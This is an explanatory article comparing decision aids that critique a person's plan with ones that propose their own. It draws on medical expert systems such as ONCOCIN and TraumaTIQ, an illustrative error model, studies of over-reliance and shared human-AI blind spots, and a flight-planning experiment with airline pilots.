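# AI that critiques a person's plan compared with AI that proposes one

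## The two designs and how their errors arise

A decision aid is a computer program that helps a person decide, for example, which drug to prescribe, how to route an aircraft around a storm, or whether a piece of code is ready for use. It can recommend a plan, which the person then accepts, changes or rejects. Or it can wait for the person's own plan and point out what seems wrong with it. Researchers have built both kinds since the early 1980s, mostly for doctors. A large language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, can do either on request.

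In a *proposing design*, the AI states its own plan or answer and the person decides whether to accept it. In a *critiquing design*, the person states a plan first and the AI, called the *critic*, comments on it. Which design leaves fewer errors depends on how often the person and the AI are each wrong, and at least as much on what people do with the AI's output.

### What goes in and what comes out

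A traditional expert system, a program that reasons from rules that specialists supplied, takes a description of a problem and returns a solution. Gertner's *Critiquing* (1994) defines a critic as a system that takes both the description and the user's proposed solution, and returns comments meant to improve that solution. Irandoust's *Critiquing systems for decision support* (2006), a survey for Canada's defence research agency, treats this extra input as what sets critics apart.

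This definition doesn't specify how the system works internally. Irandoust separates differential critics, which generate their own solution and report where the user's differs, from analytical critics, which generate no solution and check the user's against rules and constraints. A spelling checker is analytical because it can flag a misspelt word without being able to write the document. TraumaTIQ, Gertner's critic for trauma surgeons, is differential because it uses a planner that computes a full course of treatment. A hospital could therefore use the same planner in either design, showing its plan at the outset or withholding it and showing only the resulting objections once the surgeon has proposed a plan.

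The two kinds of critic tend to make different errors. An analytical critic does not detect faults that no rule covers, which leads to *missed errors*, faults in the person's plan to which the critic does not object. A differential critic can make a *false objection*, an objection to a sound part of the plan, because the plan differs from its own. Irandoust warns of this in fields where several quite different solutions are acceptable. Designers can reduce one kind of error at the risk of increasing the other. Gertner had the critic ignore minor differences, which reduces false objections but may lead to more missed errors.

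### Second opinions, alternatives and vetoes

Many real systems fall between the two designs. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviewed 113 papers on decisions that people make with language models and sorted the models' roles into 17 types. One is the second opinion, in which the model considers the same case as the person and gives its own view. If the model isn't told what the person thinks, it is a proposing system used after the person has formed a view. It returns a solution, and the person has to find the differences that a differential critic would have listed. If the model is told, it may drift towards the person's view. This is an example of *anchoring*, in which a first answer biases later judgments towards it.

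The timing of an AI's recommendation affects a person's decision even when the content is the same. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) distinguishes an AI-first workflow, where the person sees the recommendation before deciding anything, from a human-first one, where the person makes a provisional decision first. In earlier experiments it cites, people in the AI-first workflow decided faster and felt more confident, while those in the human-first workflow accepted fewer wrong recommendations.

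Chappidi and colleagues also describe a counterargument role, in which the model argues for the next-best option after the person has recorded a decision. This makes the model a critic, since its input includes the person's decision. But a critic instructed to argue against every plan will object to sound ones too, so the fact that it objects is not evidence that a plan is flawed.

Some critics also attach an alternative to the objection. In Gertner's example, which uses a human adviser, a resident orders a CT scan for a patient with a gunshot wound who is losing blood fast, and the senior physician interrupts to point out that an X-ray would show the same thing sooner. An alternative makes the objection easier to act on. It also means that the person has to decide whether to take somebody else's plan, as in the proposing design, but only when the critic objects.

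A veto removes the person's right to decline the critique. Hospital ordering systems include critiques with and without a veto, and *Interventions to improve appropriateness of laboratory testing in the intensive care unit* gives the usual names: a "soft stop" is a warning that the clinician can override, and a "hard stop" blocks the order. A hard stop can block justified exceptions along with careless orders. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review that found mostly beneficial effects from alerts, describes a nearly hard stop against prescribing the blood thinner warfarin with a particular antibiotic. The stop delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately.

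### Who checks whom

In a proposing design, the machine produces the plan and a person checks it for errors before they reach the patient. Irandoust repeats an old complaint that this arrangement asks users to monitor and sometimes overrule a machine that is supposedly more competent than they are.

In a critiquing design, the AI reviews a person's plan, and the person decides whether to accept each objection. Nobody checks for flaws the AI misses, so a plan with a missed flaw goes ahead as it would have without the AI. The choice of design therefore determines whose errors get checked and who checks them, which is a question of oversight as much as of screen layout.

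The order of work can also matter legally. The EU's AI Act puts stricter duties on systems for a list of high-risk uses. *Article 6* exempts some of these systems from the high-risk category, and a system can qualify if it improves the result of an activity a person has already completed, which seems to describe a critic. But the same provision describes exempt systems as ones that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision, and a critic that never influenced an outcome would be useless. It isn't obvious how a regulator would reconcile the two requirements for a critic that works well.

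### A simple error model

A little algebra shows where each design's errors come from. E is the share of cases that end with a flawed plan. The other quantities are also shares, and the values in the right-hand column are invented for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| h | the person's own plans that are flawed | 0.20 |
| s | flawed plans that the critic catches | 0.80 |
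| a | right objections that the person accepts | 0.75 |
| f | sound plans that draw a false objection | 0.10 |
| b | false objections that the person accepts | 0.20 |
| q | the AI's proposals that are wrong | 0.10 |
| w | wrong proposals that the person accepts | 0.70 |
| r | right proposals that the person accepts | 0.85 |

```
Critiquing:  E = h(1 - s*a) + (1 - h)*f*b
Proposing:   E = q(w + (1 - w)h) + (1 - q)(1 - r)h
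```

The critiquing formula adds up the flawed plans that nobody repaired and the sound plans that a false objection spoiled. The proposing formula adds up the cases where the person accepts a wrong proposal from the AI, rejects a wrong proposal but then makes a flawed plan, or rejects a right proposal in favour of a flawed plan.

This comparison assumes that the person's errors and the AI's are independent, that accepting a correct objection always repairs the plan and accepting a false one always spoils it, and that a person who rejects a proposal falls back on the plan they would have made alone. None of these assumptions is quite true, and independence is the least realistic.

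In an example of 1,000 cases, a person working alone would get 200 wrong. The critic catches 160 of those errors and the person accepts 120 of these correct objections, which leaves 80 flawed plans. The critic also raises 80 false objections to the 800 sound plans, and the person accepts 16 of them. The total is 96 errors, or 9.6%.

In the proposing design, the AI is wrong in 100 of the 1,000 cases. The person accepts 70 of those wrong proposals, rejects 30, and gets 6 of the 30 cases wrong unaided. The person also rejects 135 of the 900 right proposals and gets 27 of those cases wrong. The total is 103 errors, or 10.3%. The AI alone would have made 100, so with these numbers the person's review adds 3 errors overall.

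The gap between 9.6% and 10.3% is small and easy to reverse. The two designs break even at an AI error rate of about 9%, and if the AI's error rate falls to 5%, the proposing design drops to 6.65%. This comparison slightly favors proposing, since better software would presumably improve the critic too. Suppose both designs use the same AI, and as a critic it objects whenever its own plan differs from the person's. It then catches a flaw whenever its own plan is right (s = 1 − q) and raises a false objection whenever its own plan is wrong (f = q). With a and b unchanged, critiquing gives 8.1% errors when q is 0.10, against 10.3% for proposing. When q is 0.05, the figures are 6.55% and 6.65%, so in this example the advantage of critiquing shrinks as the AI gets better.

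The workload differs much more between the two designs than the error rate does. With the values in the table, the critic interrupts in 240 of the 1,000 cases, and 80 of those interruptions are false. The proposing system shows the person a plan in all 1,000. Turning the critic into a veto is equivalent to setting a and b to 1, which repairs 40 more flawed plans but spoils 64 more sound ones, raising the error rate to 12%.

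### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Four of the symbols (w, b, r and a) describe how people respond to advice, rather than anyone's skill at the task. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, uses the standard terms for these responses. *Over-reliance* is accepting wrong advice, which raises w in the proposing design and b in the critiquing one. *Under-reliance* is rejecting right advice, which lowers r and a.

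Total error does not show the difference between them. If the person becomes far more credulous, so that w rises from 0.70 to 0.88 and r from 0.85 to 0.93, the proposing design still gives exactly 10.3% errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which reports three experiments, argues for this reason that evaluations should measure responses to correct and incorrect output separately.

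*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts a case as over-reliance only if the person's first answer was right, the advice was wrong, and the person switched. If the first answer already matched the advice, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or agreed with it independently. A critiquing design automatically records the first answer, but a proposing design that shows its answer at once does not. Its observed w therefore includes both people whom the AI misled and people who would have made the same mistake alone.

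A w of 0.70 is reasonably plausible. The best experimental evidence in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, is a study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. If we treat accuracy with right suggestions as the reader's own accuracy, the model gives a w of about 0.75 for the inexperienced and 0.45 for the very experienced. These estimates are probably too high, because the right suggestions may have raised the readers' scores. The experimenters also made the first ten suggestions right to establish the system's credibility.

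### Shared blind spots

If the person's errors and the AI's were independent, the AI would be no more likely to fail on a case the person gets wrong than on any other. That is unlikely, because some cases are hard for both. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which 27 independently written versions of the same program each ran a million tests. The versions failed together substantially more often than independence predicted.

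Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how often people and language models made errors on the same items, using 3,957 questions about matters such as factual accuracy and unsafe behaviour by AI systems. Panels of three people were right on 62.5% of the questions and the model Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. Both were wrong on 22%, compared with the roughly 13% expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between errors was 0.41 for people and models and 0.60 for two different models, where 0 means no association and 1 means errors on exactly the same questions. So, at least on this material, a person is a better check on a model than another model is, but a much worse one than if their errors were independent.

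In the error model, shared blind spots hurt critiquing more than proposing. Suppose they add 30 cases per 1,000 in which the AI fails just where the person does. The critic now misses 70 flawed plans instead of 40. The person would have repaired three quarters of the extra 30 if the critic had caught them, so the error rate in critiquing rises from 9.6% to 11.85%. In proposing, the cases where both are wrong rise from 20 to 50 while each party's own error rate stays the same, and the overall error rate rises only from 10.3% to 10.75%. Each extra shared failure adds an average of *a* errors in critiquing and *r* − *w* in proposing. The second figure is small when the person accepts nearly every proposal, right or wrong, because that person was adding little independent judgement. A critic's catch rate, *s*, is therefore informative only if it is measured on flaws that its actual users make,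 and a high *s* on other people's mistakes could be badly misleading.

Showing people the machine's answer can make their errors overlap with the machine's. When Shi and colleagues gave panels of raters three candidate answers from Sonnet, overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But on questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, the panels' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The researchers did not design that comparison to establish cause, but over-reliance would produce this pattern.

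Overlap can also do harm in a subtler way, which Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) formalize in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. They define the value of an AI's information as how much it reduces a person's expected loss when added to what the person already knows, assuming ideal use of both. This value is small if the AI mostly repeats what the person knows. But the person may treat the AI's view as fresh evidence when both views rest on the same test results, an error called correlation neglect. The person then counts those results twice and becomes too sure. The benefit of the advice is the value of its added information minus the loss from this error, so it can be negative. In their model, advice always helps when overlap is low. When overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes decisions worse, and only a strong one adds enough to outweigh the double counting. When overlap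 is high, having the AI advise the person is never best, and one of the two should decide alone.

### Reading a trial

The strongest experiment for testing whether one design works better in practice is a randomized trial, which assigns patients, doctors or clinics to a design by chance. Sicker patients and more careful doctors then end up in both groups in roughly equal proportions, so a difference in results that is too large to be luck suggests that the design caused it. With small groups, however, luck alone can produce large differences.

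Trials often report results as an odds ratio. The odds of an error are the number of cases with an error divided by the number without one. If the invented numbers came from a trial with 1,000 patients on each side, the odds would be 96/904 with the critic and 200/800 with no aid, and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.42. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and a ratio below 1 means fewer errors with the critic. The risk of an error fell from 20% to 9.6%, a risk ratio of 0.48, so the odds ratio makes the improvement look larger than the risk ratio does. The difference between the two ratios grows as errors become more common.

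A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of the trial. For the critic compared with no aid, the interval runs from about 0.33 to 0.55, entirely below 1, which would mean no difference. For the critic compared with the proposing design, the odds ratio is 0.92 and the interval runs from 0.69 to 1.24. Such a trial would be compatible with a sizeable advantage for either design, so it would not show that they are equally good. A trial would need nearly 29,000 patients in each group to have the customary 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 9.6% and 10.3%.

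An interval can also be used to test error overlap against a limit set in advance. Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals measure this overlap before they adopt a model, and give an invented example in which clinician and model are both wrong in 1.5% of 1,000 cases. If their errors were independent, the expected figure would be 0.71%. They suggest rejecting the model if overlap exceeds 1.2 times the independent figure, which here is about 0.86%. The interval around the 1.5% runs from 0.9% to 2.5%, so even its lower end is slightly above the limit. Showing that a model is within the limit is much harder than showing that it exceeds it. At these error rates, a pair with independent errors would pass in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000.

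## Expert systems that reviewed doctors' plans

Programs that critiqued doctors' plans were developed partly because doctors were impatient with programs that told them what to do. In the 1970s a group at Stanford built MYCIN, an expert system that recommended antibiotics. It made good recommendations, but doctors never used it in routine care. In *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, its builders mostly blame mundane obstacles. A doctor had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a series of questions, many about laboratory results already on another Stanford computer. A consultation could take 30 minutes or even an hour. Most doctors were also satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics, so they had little reason to make the effort.

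### ONCOCIN

The group designed its next system, ONCOCIN, around paperwork that doctors had to do anyway. The system advised on chemotherapy for cancer patients in clinical trials, each of which followed a written protocol. Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues explain in *ONCOCIN* that a protocol often ran to 40 or 60 pages and a major cancer centre might use 30 to 60 of them, so a busy doctor often relied on memory for doses and tests. From May 1981, doctors in Stanford's oncology clinic could enter a patient's results into an on-screen copy of the form they usually filled in by hand. Meanwhile, the program used the protocol's rules to work out a treatment, which the doctor then approved or changed. A session took five to seven minutes.

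In this design, ONCOCIN proposed the plan, and some of the complaints were about how it responded when a doctor changed it. The program asked for a justification even when the change was tiny, for example when a different pill size was more convenient for the patient. The builders asked the project's cancer specialists how much each drug's dose could vary without the difference mattering, and the program stopped asking about changes within that range.

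By 1983 ONCOCIN already had its own plan, the doctor's plan and a test of whether the difference between them was important, which is most of what a critiquing program needs. That year Curtis Langlotz and Edward Shortliffe adapted it so that the doctor entered a treatment first. The program then computed its own treatment, compared the two and explained any significant differences. They expected this to annoy doctors less, because in most cases there would be no significant difference and the program would not interrupt.

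The rules ONCOCIN used to propose a treatment were not enough to critique one. One rule, for example, sets certain drugs at 75% of the previous dose when treatment restarts after an interrupted cycle and the patient's blood counts are good enough. It doesn't indicate whether 80% would be dangerous or merely different, or why a sensible doctor might choose it. Specialists had to supply the tolerable ranges, and Langlotz and Shortliffe had to extend the program's methods for explaining a single plan to cover the differences between two. The critic was still a research project when the Stanford group wrote about ONCOCIN's first years in the clinic, so the doctors' reactions they describe are to the version that proposed treatments.

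### ATTENDING

Gertner credits Perry Miller with introducing the critiquing model in the early 1980s in ATTENDING, an experimental system for anaesthetists. An anaesthetist entered the patient's medical problems, the planned operation and a proposed anaesthetic plan. ATTENDING then described the plan's risks and benefits and compared it with other approaches that might suit the patient.

ONCOCIN could rely on a written protocol, but questions in anaesthesia seldom have a single right answer. For example, if a patient has asthma and has eaten recently, a breathing tube protects the lungs from stomach contents, but inserting it can set off an asthma attack. Every plan for this patient carries some risk, so a system that objected to every risk would object to every plan. Miller's system therefore compared the risks of the proposed plan with those of the alternatives, using rough grades of severity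 instead of exact probabilities. It produced a critique of a few paragraphs in ordinary English, which is short enough for an anaesthetist to read when planning an operation in advance but too long for a surgeon treating a bleeding patient.

### How TraumaTIQ produced a critique

TraumaTIQ's parent system, TraumAID, plans the first hours of hospital care for patients with gunshot and stab wounds to the chest or abdomen. Its team at the University of Pennsylvania tried an early version on a laptop in the emergency room of the Medical College of Pennsylvania. Doctors had to leave the bedside to use it, and they disliked having to look through the whole plan. Much of the plan matched what they already intended, and they found it hard to tell which parts might improve on their own ideas.

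TraumaTIQ uses TraumAID's planner but shows only objections. In a trauma team, one nurse writes down findings, tests and treatments as they happen, and Gertner envisaged an electronic version of this record that would pass each entry to the program. Doctors must order a scan or an operating room before using it, and the delay leaves time for the program to show an objection before any harm is done.

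Gertner's gunshot case, in which a resident orders a CT scan where an X-ray would be faster, shows what the program has to do.

1. **Infer the goal.** The program lists the goals that the scan could serve and ranks them by relevance to this patient. Goals that TraumAID is currently pursuing come first, followed by goals that a pending test might make relevant, goals that were relevant earlier, and everything else. If several goals are equally relevant, the program favours the procedure for which the doctor has ordered the most steps. Gertner and Webber (1996), in *Reasoning about plans for effective communication of decision support*, describe this as giving the doctor the benefit of the doubt. They assume that a trained doctor is probably pursuing a sensible goal, even if the method is poor. Here the goal is to find the bleeding, which is plainly relevant.
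2. **Compare the orders with TraumAID's plan.** A mismatch can be an omission, an action without a good reason, a poor procedure for a good goal, or actions in the wrong order. The CT scan is a poor procedure for a good goal. The resident has also omitted a chest X-ray, which would show whether the bullet had travelled upwards.
3. **Drop the trivial differences.** Each error carries a penalty for the harm it might do. A panel of experts set some of the penalties and Gertner estimated others. For a missed diagnostic test, the penalty is half that for failing to treat the condition, on the rough assumption that half of the patients who need the test have the condition. Depending on the size of the penalty, the program ignores the error, mentions it or gives a warning. It comments at once on the omission of anything urgent enough, but otherwise waits up to five minutes in case the doctor is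 about to order it.
4. **Write a short comment.** The program fills in sentence templates with the action, its goal and, where it has one, a reason to prefer something else.

On the computers of the time, a full cycle took a little over half a second on average.

Gertner also worked through the real case of a patient with a stab wound just below the breastbone. The doctor ordered a chest X-ray and a tube to drain the stomach, and TraumaTIQ flagged both. It classed the X-ray as premature because nobody had yet checked the patient's breath sounds for signs of air around the lung. It classed the tube as unjustified because its knowledge base contained only one reason for using it, a suspected injury to the oesophagus.

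Doctors often use such a tube to empty the stomach before a peritoneal lavage, a test in which they wash fluid through the abdomen to look for bleeding. This doctor ordered a lavage soon afterwards. TraumAID's designers had left out this reason for using the tube because they did not consider it necessary, so the objection was probably wrong. Gertner found the same objection in many other cases and suggested either adding the missing goal or lowering the penalty. Later in the stab-wound case, the program warned the doctor to do something both "immediately" and in several hours' time, because its template for serious omissions always included the word "immediately".

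### How good the plans and critiques were

TraumAID's plans were a fairly good standard for checking a doctor's. Three trauma surgeons compared them with the care that 97 consecutive patients had actually received, without knowing which was which. Gertner reports that the surgeons judged the actual care unacceptable in 14 cases and TraumAID's plans unacceptable in 4. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, even on the least favourable assumption about how many cases appear in both counts.

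*Computer‐generated trauma management plans* (Clarke, Hayward and colleagues, 2002) reports that in 31 cases where the surgeons had treated the patient themselves, they preferred the program's plan in 25 and their own care in 6. However, the program's plans were only written down, while the doctors had been treating real patients under pressure. The judges were also local, and the lead author, John Clarke, was one of TraumAID's developers.

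This evidence supports using TraumAID in some form, but it doesn't favour critiquing over proposing. We put the two rates, 14 in 97 and 4 in 97, into the error model and kept its invented values for how people respond to advice. In that model, a critic that objects whenever its plan differs from the doctor's leaves 4.8% of plans flawed, while showing doctors its plan leaves 5.1%. The gap is far too small to show which approach is better, and both figures are slightly worse than TraumAID's own 4.1%.

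The critiques needed a separate evaluation. Gertner observes that very few developers of critiquing systems had evaluated their systems' output, though the developers of HyperCritic, a system from the Netherlands, had. The three surgeons had noted individual errors of care while rating the 97 cases, so Gertner ran TraumaTIQ on the same records and counted how often its comments matched theirs.

TraumaTIQ made 48.3% of the comments that only one surgeon had made, and 26 of the 37 (70.27%) that at least two had made. The second figure is the better estimate of the share of real errors TraumaTIQ catches, though with only 37 comments its 95% confidence interval is about 54% to 83%. Gertner, Webber and colleagues (1997) concluded in *On-line assurance in the initial definitive management of multiple trauma* that a system with timely information could produce commentary comparable to that of human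 experts.

That conclusion is a bit generous. When at least two surgeons agreed that a doctor had left something out, TraumaTIQ made the same comment only about half the time. It did better on unnecessary actions, so its misses were concentrated among omissions, which by its own penalties were the more harmful errors on average.

TraumaTIQ failed to make 11 of the agreed comments. In seven of these cases, TraumAID's approach to diagnosis was more cautious than the surgeons'. In three of those seven, the surgeons complained that the doctor had left out steps connected with opening the abdomen, while TraumaTIQ's critique was that the operation was premature and should have waited for a lavage. Following that critique would have moved the doctor further from what the surgeons wanted. Gertner's team attributed these disagreements to differences of philosophy and did not change TraumAID's reasoning.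 In at least one of the other four cases, the surgeons mistakenly criticized the doctor for not using a stomach tube, when the doctor had used one.

TraumaTIQ also frequently made comments that none of the surgeons had made. We can't treat all of these as false objections, because listing errors was not the surgeons' main task, and they sometimes noted only one error in a case they had rated unacceptable. A surgeon might also write that a procedure was missing where TraumaTIQ listed every step of it. The study therefore gives a rough estimate of missed errors but not of false objections, which lead doctors to ignore a system's comments.

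The penalties were a weak guide to the quality of care. When Gertner added up the penalties in each case, some totals exceeded the penalty for death because the sum counted overlapping errors separately. The largest penalty in each case predicted all three surgeons' overall ratings but explained little of the variation in them. The surgeons also did not agree closely with one another, which limits how well any critic could have matched them.

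### The arguments for critiquing

Miller and Gertner argued that doctors would accept a critic more readily than a system that proposed its own plan, because a critic helps with the doctor's plan and leaves the doctor in charge. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Doctors at Stanford and in Pennsylvania complained about systems that proposed plans, but those complaints don't show how much doctors would like a critic.

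Gertner planned a study that would have compared proposed plans with critiques, using the same planner for both. Trauma teams were to receive TraumAID's advice as a plan on a screen, as critiques relayed by the nurse, or as critiques in synthesized speech. However, Webber, Carberry and colleagues later wrote in *Exploiting multiple goals and intentions in decision support* that TraumAID remained "a laboratory exercise" because using it in real time depended on electronic record-keeping in the trauma centre.

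Other critiquing systems had not been much more successful. In 1996 Gertner and Webber found none on a current list of computer systems in routine clinical use. They suspected that existing critics objected too much because they compared a doctor's actions with their own and did not consider the doctor's reasons. But the work of entering data, which had kept MYCIN out of the clinic, may also have been a problem, since a critic needs the doctor's plan as well as all the patient data that a proposing system needs. ONCOCIN could collect both with little extra work because doctors had to fill in the form anyway, and *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* reports that it became more appealing as soon as it began printing their progress notes for them. In a survey by the same group, doctors ranked the ability to explain advice as the most important requirement for such a system, and both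 critiquing and proposing systems can meet it.

The claim that critics intrude less is easier to test, because it is possible to count how often a critic would have reason to comment. In the 97 trauma cases, doctors took 584 actions. TraumAID's plan already included 350 of them when the doctor ordered them, so a critic could have skipped those. The other 234 come to about 2.4 per patient. TraumaTIQ would have dropped some of these as trivial, but it would also have commented on omissions, which it found more often than unnecessary actions. A critic like this spares doctors from reading what they already know. Gertner left the question of whether several comments per patient would be tolerable in a trauma bay to the hospital study, in which doctors were to say whether the system commented too often.

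Gertner and Miller also argued that a critic can accept several good plans, since it needs to object only to unreasonable ones. TraumAID's critic inferred the doctor's goals for this purpose, but the results were disappointing. Of the 234 actions outside TraumAID's plan, the program recognized only 15 as another way to pursue a goal that it considered relevant. It linked another 69 to goals that might become relevant later, and it could not link the remaining roughly 150 to either kind of goal. Some of these were broad tests that a doctor might order without a specific goal in mind, and others served goals that TraumAID's designers had deliberately excluded. Such a critic accepts only the alternatives that somebody has put into its knowledge base. This seriously weakens the argument, because the case for critiquing is supposed to be strongest where good doctors differ.

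Gertner also argued that a less experienced doctor who sees a recommended plan might follow it blindly, whereas a system that critiques requires the doctor to think of a plan first. Gertner did not test this, and conceded that a system that proposes plans may be better for a novice who needs to get a task done rather than learn.

The closest thing to field evidence comes from a system that proposed plans. Clarke and colleagues made TraumAID available to senior residents for 15 months, and the residents used it in 40 of the 97 cases. They changed their evaluation, diagnosis or treatment in 5 of those, and the judges considered none of the changes an error. I would have expected more changes if the residents had trusted the program blindly, although those who already agreed with it had nothing to change. Five changes are also too few to rule out harm. If each change had a 50% chance of being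 an error, there would still be about a 1 in 32 chance of seeing no errors in five changes.

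## Flight planning and blood typing: two experiments on fallible aids

Gertner's planned comparison of plans with critiques never took place, but in the 1990s Philip Smith's group at Ohio State University ran similar experiments with airline pilots and with technologists who test blood. The group studied *brittleness*, the tendency of a decision aid to work well in the situations its designers foresaw and badly in others. In *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) say brittleness arises because designers can't foresee every situation, and because they may simplify the task to save time or money, misjudge how the program will behave, or make mistakes in building it. The usual safeguard is to have a person make the final decision. The experiments tested whether this safeguard works when the computer is wrong, and whether it works better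 if the person has to do the planning.

### Three versions of a flight planner

Airline crews often have to change route mid-flight because of storms, closed runways or a medical emergency. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested a program for this task on 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The program displayed a US map with current weather and a one-hour forecast, and pilots could compare up to four routes on it. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions.

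- In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route by clicking on navigation points. The computer then worked out the fuel, the arrival time and the best altitudes.
- In the on-request version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- In the automatic version, the pilot had both of these tools, but the computer also displayed a suggested route at the start of each case. It looked for a route with no turbulence and no rain at all.

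Each session lasted three hours, about half of it training. The pilots then worked through the same four cases in the same order, thinking aloud.

The sketching version resembles a critiquing design because the pilot had to produce a plan before the computer responded to it. The computer calculated how much fuel a route would use and displayed the turbulence forecast for each leg, but it never objected to a route or pointed out that a better one existed, so the pilot still had to find any faults. Such a program can neither catch an error nor make a false objection. The experiment therefore tests only the half of the critiquing design in which the person plans without first seeing the machine's answer.

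The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each version made each choice. The last four rows give the number who drew up detailed routes in more than one direction, for example one north of the storm and one south of it.

| | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: took the computer's route (sound) | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 2: took a slower southern route | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Case 3: took the computer's eastern route (poor) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
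| Case 4: took the computer's northern route (debatable) | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Case 1: drew up more than one direction | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 2: drew up more than one direction | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Case 3: drew up more than one direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Case 4: drew up more than one direction | 6 | 5 | 9 |

### How sketching changed what pilots noticed

In Case 1, a solid line of thunderstorms lay across a flight from the Portland area to Northbrook, near Chicago. The storm tops reached 37,000 feet and the aircraft could climb only to 33,000, so it had to go around. All 30 pilots went north. Nearly everyone who could get a route from the computer took it, but six of the ten sketching pilots stayed further from the storm. Layton and colleagues considered all of these routes reasonable, but they wanted to know why the sketching pilots had been more careful.

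Their explanation centers on one navigation point, called DPR. A pilot drawing the route leg by leg had to decide there whether to continue past the storm or turn south towards the destination. Choosing the next point meant zooming in on that part of the map, where the southward leg passed close to the storm's forecast position. As pilots looked at the map and considered the choice, they began to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One said, "Let's take a look at how much further north we could go."

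Pilots who got a whole route from the computer never had to make that choice. Eighteen of the 20 looked at the route on the national map, often without displaying the airways that aircraft follow, and decided it looked fine. One of them already wanted to go north, and when the computer's northern route appeared, he said, "That looks like about what I would have in mind." He did not examine how close the route came to the storm.

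The amount of information pilots looked at does not fully explain the difference. In Case 1, nine or ten pilots in every group checked the radar, and similar numbers checked the winds. The only clear difference in what they looked at was the airways, which all ten sketching pilots displayed but only five in the automatic group did. The explanation therefore depends on what question pilots had in mind when they looked at the weather, and the evidence for that is mostly what they said aloud. This evidence is reasonable for the pilots who mentioned the forecast's uncertainty but weaker for those who didn't, since a pilot can consider something without saying so.

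The researchers had predicted that pilots with automatic suggestions would think less about uncertain forecasts, but they had not realized that this would matter in Case 1. They admit that in overlooking this, they had "unintentionally mimicked" those pilots.

### Where the suggestions helped

Case 2 was a flight from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, with thunderstorms directly ahead. Pilots would find tailwinds to the north and headwinds to the south, and the southern routes they chose used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. A southern detour was still tempting because the southern storm looked smaller on the map. Four sketching pilots went south, compared with one in the on-request group and none in the automatic group.

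Three of the sketching pilots never opened the wind display. In the on-request group, seven of the ten never opened it, but nine of the ten still went north because the computer had already included the winds in its calculations. The computer made up for what the pilots had overlooked without making them better informed. A sketching pilot who overlooked the winds got no such help unless he happened to draw a route on each side and compare the fuel figures.

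Even that did not always work. Eight of the ten sketching pilots drew routes on both sides, so at least two of the four who went south must have had a northern route of their own to compare. Their northern sketches may have been poor, since there were a great many possible routes and the sketching pilots had trouble finding the efficient ones. In Case 1, two of these pilots left the original route later than they should have, which also wasted fuel.

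A critic with the same route-finding program could have dealt with this problem by waiting for the pilot to choose a southern route and then pointing out that a northern one would be eight minutes faster. The sketching version could not do this, so Case 2 counts against leaving pilots to plan alone rather than against critiquing.

### Where the suggestion was poor

The researchers chose Case 3 because the computer handled it badly. Thunderstorms were scattered over a large area between Cheyenne and San Antonio, with tops between 28,000 and 43,000 feet. When the computer searched for a route with no turbulence and no rain, it found one to the east that passed between two severe storms and very close to the forecast position of an intense one. The aircraft would get through if the forecast was exactly right, but summer storms in Texas are notoriously changeable, and these two could have grown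 and merged. The computer made no allowance for this because it treated the forecast as certain.

With slightly looser limits, allowing light turbulence and light rain, the same program recommended a better route to the west. Pilots in the on-request group could therefore get either route, depending on what they asked for. Those in the automatic group saw the eastern route first and had to change the limits or sketch a route themselves to get a western one.

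One of the ten sketching pilots chose the poor eastern route, as did three of the ten in the on-request group and four of the ten in the automatic group. The automatic group did the most comparing, with nine of its ten pilots drawing up routes in more than one direction, against five of the ten who sketched. This makes it hard to explain the automatic group's choices by saying that pilots trusted the computer too much to check.

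Layton and colleagues describe how this happened for several of them. These pilots saw the computer's eastern route and then produced a western alternative to compare with it. The turbulence display showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the western route, so they rejected it. Seeing no other plausible option, they went back to the computer's route without checking it for its most important fault, which was that it depended on an exact forecast. The turbulence didn't have to rule out the western route, since a pilot in the on-request group dealt with it by planning to fly that leg at a higher altitude.

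These choices count as over-reliance, but Layton and colleagues call that label "shallow", and their data support this view. The pilots did check the computer's work, so telling them to check it more carefully would have helped little. They needed something that directed their attention to the uncertain forecast.

Planning alone did not guarantee that either. The sketching pilot who chose the eastern route did so without any suggestion. He drew his route one leg at a time, picking the next point that looked safest, which led him between the two storms. He never compared the whole route with a western one. Drawing leg by leg had made sketching pilots more careful in Case 1, but in Case 3 it led this pilot to the worse route. When the researchers talked to them afterwards, he and a pilot from the automatic group who had also chosen the eastern route both said the western one was clearly better.

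The table shows only that the other nine sketching pilots avoided the computer's mistake, not that they all found good routes. One went all the way around the eastern side of the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. Two others made six attempts each before settling on a route.

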